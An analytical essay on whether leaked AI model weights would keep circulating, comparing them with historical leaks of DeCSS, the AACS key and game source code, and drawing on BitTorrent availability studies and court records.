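# Demand for redistributing leaked AI models compared with demand for DVD keys and game code

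## What does it take for a leaked file to keep circulating?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) on servers they control, and sell access to the models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights the public may download. If somebody put a frontier model's weights online without permission, its developer would have no technical way to take back the leaked model.

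For a leaked file to keep circulating, somebody has to store it and supply the bandwidth to send it, somebody usually has to convert it into a form that others can run, and enough people have to want it for the effort to seem worthwhile. Internet users have done all this before with files that companies wanted gone, including a program for decrypting DVDs, a key for high-definition discs and the source code of several games. Those cases are an imperfect guide to who might do the same for a model, because the files were much smaller and people wanted them for other purposes.

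People who want to use a leaked file may not be willing to pass it on. Many people download and never upload, and some holders of a valuable file would rather nobody else had it.

### The files

DeCSS, a small program from 1999, decrypts DVDs. Film studios had encrypted their discs with the Content Scramble System and gave the keys to makers of DVD players only under licence. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a person could use DeCSS to copy a film from a DVD to a hard disk, then play, compress or send the copy like any other computer file. The program came out of an attempt to play DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed DVD player at the time.

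The AACS processing key is a sixteen-byte number used by the Advanced Access Content System, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. It does not unlock ordinary DVDs. Someone who bought a high-definition film could unlock it using the key and a suitable program. The CITP Blog, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explained at the time that earlier attackers had needed a separate key for each title, whereas this one apparently worked on every HD DVD or Blu-ray disc then on the market.

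Game source code is the human-readable text from which a studio builds a game. A player who can program can use it to modify the game, adapt it to other machines or look for material the studio cut. Model weights let a user train the model further for other tasks and run it without an account, per-request fees or monitoring by the developer.

DeCSS and the AACS key were valuable because people already had discs at home to use them on. A leaked model's value is entirely in its weights, so the whole file has to be sent over the network.

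### Who does what

Redistribution involves several jobs, and the people who do them need not know one another. The first uploader puts the file where strangers can reach it. Seeders and mirrors keep it available. A seeder holds a complete copy and uploads it to others over the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, while a mirror is another copy at a different web address or account. A repackager converts the file into a form more people can use, which for a model usually means compressing the weights and publishing the smaller version. Builders make derivatives, such as a program that incorporates the leaked code or a model with additional training, and end users run the result.

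Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS as a ready-to-run program. Within months, other people had published it as source code in various forms, and hundreds of websites had begun hosting copies.

The jobs need very different numbers of people. One person is enough to upload the file first, and one good repackager can serve everyone who comes later. There may be millions of end users, but they don't help keep the file available unless they also upload it.

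### How BitTorrent works

An ordinary download comes from one server, whose owner pays for all the traffic and receives all the takedown notices (legal demands from rights holders to remove material). BitTorrent spreads the traffic among the people who want the file. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes how the publisher's software divides the file into pieces, typically of 256 kilobytes, and records a checksum for each in a small companion file, the torrent. A server called a tracker gives each newcomer the addresses of other participants. The newcomer's software fetches pieces from several of them, checks each piece against its checksum and immediately offers it to others.

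BitTorrent can greatly reduce the uploading a server must do to distribute a large file. A single server uploading at 100 megabits per second would need about two and a half years to send a terabyte to a thousand people. In a BitTorrent swarm, the group of computers exchanging a file, the same server could in principle send each piece once, and the downloaders would copy it to one another.

During a download, uploading to others can speed up the download, because each participant's software gives priority to those who send it data fastest. It has four priority places, one of which is reserved for trying out other participants and rotates every thirty seconds. This incentive ends when the download finishes. A seeder already has every piece and gets nothing back from the swarm, so people seed out of generosity, or sometimes by oversight, because the program keeps uploading until they close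 it.

Many BitTorrent users stop sharing a file soon after they download it. Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009), in *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, tracked 46,227 torrents from Mininova, then a very large public index, over 38 days from December 2008. More than 38% lost all their seeders, the users who share a complete copy, within the first month. In a closer study of 832 torrents the following summer, three quarters of seeders stayed online for less than four hours.

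However, in 14% of cases where a torrent had no seeders, the remaining downloaders still held every piece of the file between them. These torrents were more popular, averaging about 281 downloaders online an hour before the last seeder left, compared with 112 for the torrents that failed. Seeders also returned to 64% of the torrents that had run out of them, after gaps averaging 43 hours. Kaune and colleagues attributed this less to generosity than to default settings, because many programs rejoin old torrents whenever the user starts the program.

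Obscure files are the hardest to keep in circulation. According to *An Empirical Study on Content Bundling in BitTorrent Swarming System* (2010), poor availability of unpopular content is a fundamental limitation of the protocol. Publishers can ease it by bundling several files into one torrent, so that people who come for one file help keep the others available. The measurements are old, and connections have improved since, but the underlying incentive problem is part of the protocol's design.

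### Persistence and reach

A leaked file persists if at least one complete copy stays obtainable, and its reach is the number of people who obtain and use a copy. A simple model shows how much persistence and reach can differ.

Suppose that *n* people seed a file and that each is online at any given moment with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them are offline together with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that somebody can supply a complete copy is therefore

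1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With three casual seeders, each online a tenth of the time (*p* = 0.1), the chance that at least one is online at a given moment is 27%. With fifty casual seeders it is 99.5%, and with three dedicated seeders (*p* = 0.9) it is 99.9%. Even with only three casual seeders, a downloader who tries on ten well-separated occasions has a 96% chance of finding one online at least once.

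A few people can keep a leaked file available as long as they keep uploading it. Its availability doesn't depend on how many people download it. Three dedicated seeders could keep a file available for years even if only a few dozen specialists ever download it. A file that a million people download in its first week could be unavailable a year later if none of them keep uploading it.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that seeders are online independently of one another. Bhagwan, Savage and Voelker tested that assumption in *Understanding Availability*, using Overnet, another file-sharing network, in January 2003. They probed a random sample of computers every twenty minutes for a week, and 1,468 of them answered at least once. For 80% of pairs, knowing that one computer was online changed the probability that the other was online by no more than 0.2, which is reasonably close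 to independence. But the number online rose and fell with the time of day, and the sample shrank by about 32 computers a day. Across the whole network, newcomers made up more than a fifth of each day's active computers, and old ones left at about the same rate. In a real swarm, *n* and *p* therefore change over time, and the swarm survives only if new seeders replace those who leave.

A leak adds shared risks that such measurements do not capture. An arrest, a court order or the release of a better model could send many seeders offline in the same week. If fifty casual seeders provide 99.5% availability, a one-in-five chance of an event that removes them all lowers it to about 80%. Adding fifty more seeders exposed to the same event barely raises it. A few seeders in different countries, with different reasons for keeping the file, may keep it available more reliably than a hundred members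 of one forum.

Legal pressure can also increase the number of copies. When the licensing body behind AACS sent demand letters in 2007, thousands of people responded by reposting the key, according to *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* and its companion posts on Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Edward Felten's blog. Whether people would do the same with a leaked model depends in part on how much of a burden reposting would be.

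### The cost of one more copy

Sharing a DVD key takes essentially no storage or bandwidth, since anyone can paste it into a comment. Leaked source code takes little. Trend Micro, a security company, reported that the file that exposed the source of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in March 2026 was 59.8 MB. Game archives vary more in size. TechSpot reported a 4 GB file of code from *Grand Theft Auto V* and a rumour that the complete source was around 200 GB.

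Weights are larger still. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of a model that size in October 2026, so a file this large is realistic, although the developers of closed frontier models generally don't publish their models' sizes.

| What circulates | Size | Time to send one copy at 100 Mbit/s |
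|---|---|---|
| AACS processing key | 16 bytes | effectively none |
| Source code on the scale of Claude Code | 60 MB | about 5 seconds |
| A modest archive of game code | 3 GB | 4 minutes |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 TB | about 22 hours |

Upload time is a serious obstacle for the terabyte model in the last row, given the seeding times that Kaune and colleagues found. A seeder who stays for four hours at 100 Mbit/s can send 180 GB, which is sixty copies of a 3 GB file but less than a fifth of the model. Many home connections upload more slowly, and at 20 Mbit/s a single copy takes more than four and a half days. The transfer is still feasible because BitTorrent can resume an interrupted download and combine pieces from many people. But it requires either a large crowd or a few people who leave their machines running for days, and each of them has to give up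 a terabyte of disk space. Upload time is one reason a compressed copy may spread further than the original. At half a byte per parameter, the same model is 500 GB and takes about 11 hours to send at 100 Mbit/s.

Felten made a similar comparison on Freedom to Tinker when he argued against the AACS licensing body. Its real concern was the copying of films, in files of more than a gigabyte. He argued that if it could not stop people from sharing those files, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing a sixteen-byte key, since any tactic that worked on the key should work better on the films. By the same reasoning, the failure to suppress a key is weak evidence that nobody could suppress a terabyte of weights. The circulation of large film files is a closer precedent, although even those files were hundreds of times smaller than the weights.

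### The darknet argument

The best-known general argument that leaks are irreversible is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content without permission, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some users will always get hold of any widely distributed object in a form that permits copying, that users will copy it "if it is possible and interesting to do so", and that fast connections link those users together. It follows that copy protection can delay the first unauthorised copy but cannot contain its spread, because a single copy can supply everyone. Their example of a break that spread beyond control was DeCSS, which appeared on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts.

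Biddle and colleagues thought the darknet had weaknesses. Early music servers and the file-sharing service Napster had depended on central machines, and lawyers shut them down. Networks without a central machine, such as Gnutella, were vulnerable because of free riding, or downloading without sharing. A tiny fraction of Gnutella's computers supplied most of the content, which gave lawyers a short list of targets. Biddle and colleagues expected that if legal pressure closed the public networks, people would return to sharing within circles of friends, where outsiders could hardly observe them. A few enthusiasts who belonged to several circles would carry popular files from one to the next.

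For a leaked model, the argument gives better reason to expect that copies will survive than that many people will use them. A few private groups with large disks could preserve a terabyte file indefinitely. But Biddle and colleagues also listed "ubiquitous rendering devices" among the things a darknet needs, meaning widely available machines that can play or run what people copy. Almost any computer in 2002 could play a song, whereas few people now own a machine that can run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed. Biddle and colleagues added that file size and legal alternatives matter, since only a determined or very price-sensitive person at the time would download a film that a shop rented out for a few dollars. Open-weight models are the obvious legal alternative to a leaked one.

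The argument is also limited to goods that a seller distributes to thousands or millions of anonymous customers, and it expressly excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. The weights of a closed frontier model are an industrial secret until they leak. Whoever takes them first may be the only outsider who has them, and may prefer to keep it that way.

### Exclusive value

Exclusive value is the benefit of having something that rivals lack, which the holder loses by sharing it. A song has almost none, since a listener enjoys it just as much when others have it too. The unreleased code of a popular game has some, because a collector can trade it for other rarities and a seller of cheats can find flaws before competitors do. TechSpot quoted an X user who wrote in December 2023 that the *Grand Theft Auto V* code was circulating in group chats "despite efforts to privatize it again".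 For a company or a state with the only stolen copy of a frontier model, exclusive value could outweigh everything else.

Someone who holds a leaked file and weighs the consequences will publish it only if the rewards, such as reputation, gratitude or the satisfaction of defying somebody, outweigh the effort of sending it, the legal risk and the lost value of exclusive access. The features that make a model worth stealing also make it worth withholding, so willingness to share a model can fall as interest in using it rises.

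The value of having exclusive access to a file is easily lost when many people hold it. The formula for seeders applies here too, with holders in place of seeders and the chance of publishing in place of the chance of being online. If twenty people hold a file and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. After that, the others no longer have exclusivity as a reason to hold back. Secrecy lasts longer when only one or two parties have the file, or when the holders work for an employer that can punish them for publishing it, such as an intelligence service.

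## Who posted the DVD keys, and why?

The people who kept posting DeCSS were a small group with strong ties to Linux, and many of them seem to have posted it as a protest. Far more DVD owners wanted to copy films, but that gave them no reason to put a decryption program on a website, and within a few years there were easier programs for copying. The AACS key is a more extreme case, because most of the people who reposted it in 2007 probably had no use for it at all.

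### How DeCSS spread

Some programmers were ready to spread a DVD decryption program before DeCSS existed. Linux users had set up a forum to look for a way around the encryption. In July 1999 a commenter on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, urged others to download some newly released decoding code and pass it on as widely as possible. The commenter wrote that it might turn out to be illegal to use, "but at least it will be out there for others to work with." The California Court of Appeal quoted this comment in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) and concluded that a worldwide audience was waiting to download and repost DeCSS when it appeared.

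The ready-to-run version of DeCSS came out on 6 October 1999, and the source code followed about three weeks later. In November, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters to website operators and internet providers that hosted the program or linked to it. About 25 of the sites came down. On 27 December the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption to manufacturers, sued every operator it could identify. It told the court it had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 countries, and that about 93 were still up.

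The lawsuit made people more determined to spread the program. According to the California Court of Appeal, some defendants refused to take their copies down, and programmers began a campaign of civil disobedience to distribute the code as widely as they could before trial. They handed out diskettes at the courthouse, ran contests for new ways to spread the code, and printed parts of it on T-shirts, which were no use for copying films. Andrew Bunner, whose appeal produced the ruling, had a more practical motive. He was a part-time Linux user who had read about DeCSS on Slashdot and thought other Linux users would find it useful.

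Some distributors were outside this circle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2003), a digital-rights group, argued on Bunner's behalf that more than a hundred people and organisations had distributed DeCSS before the injunction. They included Download.com, a popular software archive run by the news company CNET. EFF was an advocate in the case, but if its account is right, ordinary computer owners could for a time get DeCSS from a site they already used for software, run by a company with no evident quarrel with the film studios.

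A second lawsuit, in New York, did more to turn posting into a cause. In January 2000 eight film studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website offered DeCSS. They invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for getting around copy protection. When Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a preliminary injunction, Corley removed the program but kept a list of links to other copies, and asked readers "all throughout the world" to mirror the files. By July the list had grown to nearly five hundred links, according to Kaplan's August 2000 ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*.

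Kaplan banned Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both bans in November 2001. The appeals judges noted that the industry had sent letters to many of the hundreds of sites offering the program, with only partial success.

Corley's lawyers had argued that an injunction was pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted this troubled him, and compared the program to a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after doctors find the first patient. But he thought accepting the argument would reward defendants for persuading others to break the law. The California Court of Appeal gave the program's spread much more weight. In 2004 it held that the injunction against Bunner had been unwarranted, partly because a court cannot protect a trade secret that the public already knows.

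Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* reported that copies of DeCSS were still plentiful on the web nearly four weeks after Kaplan's decision. By then, *2600* had replaced its links with more than 200 plain-text addresses that readers could paste into a browser. The Los Angeles Times' *DVD Group Seeks Reversal of Ruling on Decoding Tool* credited the industry with some success in stopping the spread by suing individuals, and reported that the licensing body had sued hundreds of people in California. Both accounts could be true if the lawsuits deterred casual posters but not committed ones.

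### Signs of consumer demand

Kaplan saw good evidence that people wanted DeCSS for copying films. Corley's site had at first promoted it as a way to get free movies. Advertisements for decrypted films began to appear online in substantial numbers in late 1999, soon after the program came out, and one website listed 650 titles for sale, trade or free download. Kaplan also doubted Johansen's account of building a Linux player, because DeCSS ran on Windows and Johansen knew that users could copy the decrypted files like any others. Kaplan thought Johansen broke the encryption for its own sake and to show his talent, in which case he would have gained nothing by keeping the program secret.

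Copying a film with DeCSS was slow, though. The studios' expert needed 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt a disc of *Sleepless in Seattle* and, after compressing the film, 10 to 20 hours to match the sound to the picture. Trading the result for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger from a chat room took about six more hours. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of a specific occasion when someone had decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. Kaplan still considered the threat obvious, which was a reasonable inference given how soon the advertisements followed the program.

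None of this explains why people mirrored DeCSS. Film traders needed to download it only once, and could then offer films, which were what other traders wanted. Publishing the program as well would have attracted the studios' lawyers and gained them nothing. Kaplan's evidence shows that people wanted to use DeCSS, but we need other sources to learn why people passed it on.

### What the posters wrote

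Eschenfelder, Howard and Desai (2005), in *Who posts DeCSS and why?*, looked for those motives on the websites. They searched AltaVista, then a major search engine, for English-language pages containing the program's name in January 2001 and again in March 2003. After discarding duplicates and pages that did not offer the program, they had 28 sites from the first search and 23 from the second. They sorted the arguments on each site into categories and checked that different readers sorted them the same way.

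Most posters gave no reason. Many sites contained only a file name, and most had fewer than 200 words about DeCSS. Eschenfelder and colleagues found no site that presented the program as a tool for piracy. Posters who gave a reason most often argued that people who buy a DVD should be able to play it on any operating system they like. The second most common argument was that the film industry was using lawsuits and threatening letters to scare people. Other posters objected to copyright law or argued that banning the code violated free speech.

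More than four fifths of the sites mentioned free or open-source software, such as Linux, which anyone may study and change. Only five sites in each sample mentioned the law. Eschenfelder and colleagues concluded that much of the posting was protest, often about free speech or companies' conduct rather than copyright itself.

Sites that posted the code without giving a reason are harder to interpret. A file name in a list of downloads might mean that an archive had collected every DVD program it could find. It might also have been a show of support that people familiar with the dispute would recognize without explanation. Some posters were plainly making a point, because they published DeCSS in forms that nobody could run without further work, such as a very large prime number, a screenshot, or a portrait of the film industry's chief lobbyist with the code embedded in it. David Touretzky,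 a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept a gallery of such versions to show how hard it is to separate code from speech. Posters may also have hoped that a version that could not run would be safer in court.

Teaching was another reason to link to DeCSS. *OTHER DeCSS ISSUES*, a lecture slide hosted by the computing association USENIX, describes a law professor's copyright course site that linked to pages where students could find DeCSS. Students in the speaker's own course also shared such addresses. The speaker thought all of this would be illegal under the reasoning in Corley's case.

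The same researchers also followed posting and linking over 26 months that coincided with the New York lawsuit. Both declined, but seven sites kept their copies throughout, which is more than enough for a file to persist. A growing number of sites offered versions that could not run. By then DeCSS was obsolete as a way to decrypt DVDs, and the researchers were surprised that anyone still bothered with it. They suggested that it survived mainly as a political symbol.

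DeCSS did not appear everywhere people copied films, though one might expect it to if demand for copied films had driven the posting. In *The limits of DeCSS posting*, Eschenfelder, Desai and colleagues (2005) drew a sample of 87 websites from Google searches in spring 2004. The searches covered the fifteen countries then in the European Union, mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Posting was most common in the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. They found few sites posting the program in Hong Kong, Ireland, Italy or Greece, and none in mainland China, Macau, Luxembourg, Spain or Portugal.

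The blank in mainland China is suggestive because pirated films were easy to find there, but it has other possible explanations. Shoppers who can buy a cheap pirated disc don't need to decrypt one, and Google may have indexed Chinese sites poorly. The political meaning of DeCSS also varied by place. *Global copyright protest?* (Eschenfelder, Desai and colleagues, 2005) found substantial evidence of protest posting in the European Union, some in Hong Kong and little in mainland China, where pages tended to treat the program as an audio-visual or cracking tool. It did not find strong evidence of a worldwide protest against copyright law.

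All these studies depend on what a search engine indexed. Search engines favoured popular pages, missed new or obscure sites, and did not cover copies of the program sent by email or in chat rooms. During the 26 months, AltaVista also went from displaying at most 200 results for a search to displaying all of them, so some of the apparent changes may have come from the search engine. The researchers did not interview the posters, and anyone who feared a lawsuit had good reason to avoid mentioning piracy.

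The timing of the samples matters more, because the first dates from fifteen months after DeCSS appeared and five months after Kaplan's ruling. By then, the less committed posters could have dropped out. The studies are therefore weak evidence about who posted DeCSS in its first weeks, when Download.com apparently carried it and Corley's site promised free films. They are better evidence about the people who kept it online after the excitement had passed and a court had ruled against posting it.

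### Where the people who copied DVDs went

In August 2000 Kaplan judged DeCSS to be the best program of its kind. It worked on more discs than its rivals, and a website that promoted the compression software DivX for copying films recommended using DeCSS first. Free programs soon overtook it. DVD Decrypter, for Windows, made copying a disc much simpler. DVD Shrink compressed a film to fit on a blank disc and kept the sound and picture together, which spared people the long job that the studios' expert had faced. An American company called 321 Studios also sold copying software in shops until a federal court ruled against it in 2004.

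Linux users also got what they had asked for. The VideoLAN project, a group of volunteers who write free media software, published libdvdcss, a library that lets players such as VLC play encrypted discs directly. The most common argument on the sites that Eschenfelder, Howard and Desai studied was about being able to do this, so even the posters who made that argument no longer needed DeCSS to play discs.

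Reliable figures for how many people used each program are scarce. Nobody totaled downloads of the free ones across the many sites that hosted them, and a seller's own figures during a lawsuit are not neutral. But anyone who only wanted to copy or watch a DVD in 2003 had a better choice than DeCSS, and 23 of the English-language sites that AltaVista found that March still offered it.

Ordinary users wanted to play or copy a disc, so they moved from the file that had made the headlines to whichever program was easiest to use. If people can get what a leaked file offers more easily elsewhere, most of its users will probably leave it too, while a small group keeps the original online for other reasons.

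### The AACS key

In 2007 far more people joined in. A member of Doom9, a forum about DVD decryption, published the AACS processing key on 11 February. It attracted little attention outside specialist circles for about two months. In mid-April the body that licensed AACS began sending legal notices to websites that carried the key, and asked Google to stop returning results for searches for it. On 30 April a blogger published the key and asked readers to spread it. Users of Digg, a site where readers voted news stories up or down, gave an article about it 15,000 votes and put it on the front page.

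Digg received its own legal letter on 1 May. Its managers removed the articles and began closing the accounts of people who posted the key. Users responded by flooding the site with the key, often disguised as song lyrics or as bands of colour whose values encoded it. At one point, links to the key and attacks on Digg filled the front page. Kevin Rose, Digg's founder, then announced that the site would stop deleting the key and accept the consequences.

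A Google search for the number returned nearly 300,000 results on the morning of 2 May, and almost 700,000 by that Friday. These figures are rough, because Google estimates its totals and many of the pages were news reports or comment threads whose owners had not decided to publish the number. Even so, they are about a thousand times larger than Corley's list in July 2000, which had nearly five hundred links.

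Felten, writing on Freedom to Tinker that week, gave two reasons why people were so angry, neither of which has much to do with watching films. The first was that internet users dislike censorship and tend to respond by copying whatever somebody is trying to remove. The second, which he thought outsiders were missing, was that the key was a number. People who knew mathematics or computing found it absurd that a company could pick a number at random and then claim to control who wrote it down.

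Probably few of the people who posted the key could have used it, though nobody surveyed them. Using it required a disc, a suitable program and a computer drive that could read high-definition discs, and both high-definition formats had been on sale for only about a year. Anyone with the equipment needed only one copy of the key, which had been available on Doom9 since February.

The timing also suggests that people did not repost the key mainly to use it. If they had, the wave of copies should have come soon after 11 February, when the key was new. It came eleven weeks later, after the letters. The number of copies in May 2007 therefore reflects how many people were annoyed and had a minute to repost the key.

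Protest on this scale depended on each person having to do and risk little. Posting DeCSS took some web space and, at least for Americans, a willingness to take a legal risk. Reposting the AACS key took only a line of text, and the number of people posting it protected each of them, since no company could sue everyone. A person who wanted to protest by mirroring a frontier model's weights would have to store and send something like a terabyte. That would exclude almost everyone who took part in the Digg revolt, though it might not exclude people as committed as those behind the last DeCSS sites. Some people already keep copies of AI models because they fear the originals will disappear.

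Besides sending letters, the licensing body could use AACS to change the keys on new discs, so that a leaked key would still open old films but fail on later ones. It had announced such a change on 16 April, two weeks before the revolt, so most of the reposting happened when the key was already due to be replaced. On 17 May, a week before discs with the new key reached the shops, somebody claimed to have extracted that key from a preview copy of the *Matrix* films. An anonymous commenter posted it on Felten's blog six days later.

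The second key was now the useful one for anyone buying new discs, but it caused nothing like the Digg revolt. People kept printing and quoting the first key, which had become famous because somebody had tried to suppress it.

Revoking the leaked key limited its use, even though the people who broke AACS soon caught up. The developer of a leaked AI model could not do the same, because the weights do not depend on new discs and a copy keeps all the abilities it had when it leaked. The copy would lose value only as better models became available.

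The old key also kept circulating after it had almost no conceivable use. In 2007 a programmer slipped it into the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It stayed there for seventeen and a half years, copied with every release, until a developer removed it in 2024 during a routine clean-up.

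## Who copied leaked source code from games and from Claude Code?

Only people who can program can use leaked source code directly. In three well-known game leaks, a few people held the stolen files privately before anyone published them. This lasted a few weeks at most for *Half-Life 2* and fifteen months for *Grand Theft Auto V*. Small groups of programmers then worked on the code, while a much larger audience waited to see or play the results. Anthropic, by contrast, published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code by mistake, so nobody outside the company had a head start.

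### Half-Life 2

The American studio Valve had planned to release *Half-Life 2* in September 2003. That month a German hacker, Axel Gembe, broke into its network. According to Kotaku Australia, he took the source code and enough artwork and other files for people to build a working but unfinished version of the game. The code reached the public on 2 October. The next day, the programmer Willison (2003) put its size at 100 MB in *Outlook not so good*.

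Gembe has said he did not upload the code himself. He says he shared it with one other person, who broke a promise to keep it private.

Willison's biggest worry was that cheaters would take the game's engine apart, but most people who downloaded the files probably just wanted to play a game that was already late. The leak suited them unusually well because even someone who had never compiled a program could walk around in the game. It contained a playable build and about 1,300 maps, according to *Development of Half-Life 2*, a page on the fan-written encyclopedia Combine OverWiki.

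Valve asked players to help find the thief. Police in Germany arrested Gembe in 2004, and a court later gave him two years' probation. None of this removed the copies, but once Valve released the finished game in November 2004, anyone who only wanted to play it could buy a far better version. The old files still interested fans who wanted to know what Valve had cut. These fans sort the game's development into unofficial "Alpha" and "Beta" periods, and some have rebuilt abandoned levels as playable modifications.

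### Nintendo's archives

Curiosity about the past was a stronger motive in the Nintendo leaks, since most of the files concerned old consoles and games. Between March and May 2018, Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, broke into Microsoft and Nintendo servers. Clark pleaded guilty in 2019 and received a suspended sentence. Clark had reportedly sent the data to several acquaintances, who began posting it on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Some files may instead have come from a contractor that helped Nintendo design the Wii.

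The posters released the material in batches. A few early Pokémon designs and game files appeared in 2018. The most prominent leaks came in 2020, when source code for several consoles came out in May and a large collection of prototypes, which fans named the Gigaleak, followed in July. By early May 2020, an estimated 3 GB of files was public, reportedly from a two-terabyte drive. Whoever had the rest could decide what to release and when, and new batches were still appearing in July 2021.

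Fans and preservationists, who try to save old games and records of their development, were looking for things Nintendo had never shown. They found an early version of *Yoshi's Island* in which Yoshi was not the main character, and a 3D model of Luigi made for *Super Mario 64*. Players had argued for years over whether Luigi was hidden in that game, and the model showed that Nintendo had at least meant to include him. Fans used leaked map data from *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* to reconstruct a dungeon previously seen only in screenshots. Others used source code from a later Mario game to find the original sound samples for the *Super Mario World* soundtrack, and recreated the music as it would have sounded before Nintendo compressed it to fit the console.

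The leak also contained software for the WorkBoy, a cancelled accessory that would have turned a Game Boy into an electronic organiser. People used the software to confirm that one of the two known prototypes worked.

This work took few people. Somebody had to recognise an unlabelled model as Luigi or get decades-old code to run, but once they published a picture or video, everyone else could enjoy the discovery without downloading anything. How much the files taught people about Nintendo's history is therefore a poor guide to how many people kept copies.

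Some of the people best able to use Nintendo's leaked code refused to use it. The volunteers behind Dolphin, an emulator that lets computers run GameCube and Wii games, said that using any of it would immediately end the project. Emulator developers in the United States can defend their work in court if they wrote it themselves by studying how a console behaves, but a developer who has read Nintendo's code would find it hard to prove that none of it ended up in the emulator.

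Preservationists hesitated because they did not know whether they could lawfully use files of uncertain origin, and because the material included developers' personal files and, in a later batch, a manager's email backup. This limited what people built openly but did little to reduce the number of copies, since anonymous collectors had no project or reputation to protect.

Nintendo's public response was restrained. Its president told shareholders in June 2022 that the company had worked with outside experts and tightened its information security. The leak probably did little financial harm, because most of the material was more than a decade old.

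A separate hack in 2024 exposed newer material from Game Freak, the studio that makes the main Pokémon games, including source code, concept art and employees' personal information. Fans called the leak the Teraleak because it reportedly came to more than a terabyte. That is about the size of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, but a Pokémon fan could take just one drawing or document from it, while a model doesn't run with a large part of its weights missing.

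### Private trading in the GTA V code

The *Grand Theft Auto V* leak offers the best evidence of what people do with a leaked file while it is still scarce. In September 2022, a hacker stole the game's source code and footage of its unfinished sequel from the studio Rockstar Games. Bailey reported in the GamesRadar article *GTA 5 is effectively open source now* that cheat makers and other hackers traded the code privately from then until a series of public downloads began on 24 December 2023. Part of the code had leaked earlier, in November 2022, according to DSOGaming (2023).

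Cheat makers wanted to keep their head start over rivals, but it wore off even without a public leak. Bailey cited Tez2, a longtime member of the Rockstar fan community, who said some cheat developers had held the code since 2022 and that Rockstar had built its newer defences with their methods in mind. Bailey therefore expected the public release to make little difference to cheating.

Accounts of the sale that led to the release conflict, and nobody has verified them. According to leaked private messages described by Insider Gaming, a modding group bought the code for $2,000 and tried to resell it for up to $6,000. The group found no buyer, even after lowering the price, and one member then decided to publish the code. A long essay by members of the modding community instead alleged that several modders had pooled their money for access and that one of them later shared the link and its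 password. GamesRadar summarised the essay in *73,000 words of drama about GTA 5 RP mod team's acquisition*, and Gameranx gave the price in that version as €7,000.

SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked* (2023) reports another reason. The person who claimed to have published the code told vx-underground, an account that reports on malware and hacking, that they wanted to stop people from cheating buyers by falsely claiming to have the code. The message posted with the code also called for the release of Arion Kurtaj, whom a British court had just confined to a secure hospital for hacking Rockstar and other companies.

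If either price is roughly right, the code was very cheap for a game that had sold 190 million copies. One likely reason is that buyers could not easily tell the real code from a fake before paying, and the fraud that the leaker complained about would have made them warier. Another is that a buyer who paid for scarce code could not stop the seller from selling it again.

A failed resale is a plausible trigger for the leak, even if the details in Insider Gaming's messages are wrong, because a holder who can't find a buyer has little to lose by publishing. Each sale had also given the code to more people who could leak it, with their own reasons for doing so, such as quarrels. Private trading delayed the public release by fifteen months but probably made it more likely.

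### What modders made of it

Custom builds of the game appeared within days of the public release. Bailey reported that some fans hoped for new stories on the scale of official expansions, since modders could now change any part of the game. The most visible results since then have been ports, which run on machines Rockstar never released the game for. PC owners already had the game and plenty of mods, but people with a Nintendo Switch or a phone had no official version to install.

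Porting took much longer than copying the code. In March 2024, one group was trying to bring GTA 5 to the Switch, Android and Linux, according to GameSpot's *GTA 5 Modders Reportedly Trying To Make Switch And Android Ports*. 80 Level described an early demonstration that showed two minutes of an indoor scene running on a Switch. A modder called Mojso announced a Switch port in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the leak. Mojso was also working on a phone version that would need 65 GB of storage, according to Android Authority's *An unofficial GTA 5 Android port might be coming soon* (2026).

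Neither project lasted. In September 2026, Rockstar updated its rules for modders to prohibit unofficial ports. VGC's *Modder who taunted 'try me Rockstar' with GTA 5 Switch port* (2026) reports that Mojso posted a screenshot of the rule on 20 September and dared the studio to act. Three days later, the chat service Discord closed the group's server for copyright infringement. By 28 September, lawyers for Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, had been in touch, and Mojso announced that the group would shut down on 3 October. *The dream of running GTA V natively on Android just died* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the group had to stop without releasing its code.

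Take-Two could stop Mojso's group because the group wanted an audience. Its name, chat server and public X account helped it attract players, but the lawyers could also use them to find whom to contact. A person who quietly keeps the original leaked archive on a disk needs none of these. Legal pressure on people who build on leaked code can therefore prevent a usable version from reaching the public while the source code keeps circulating.

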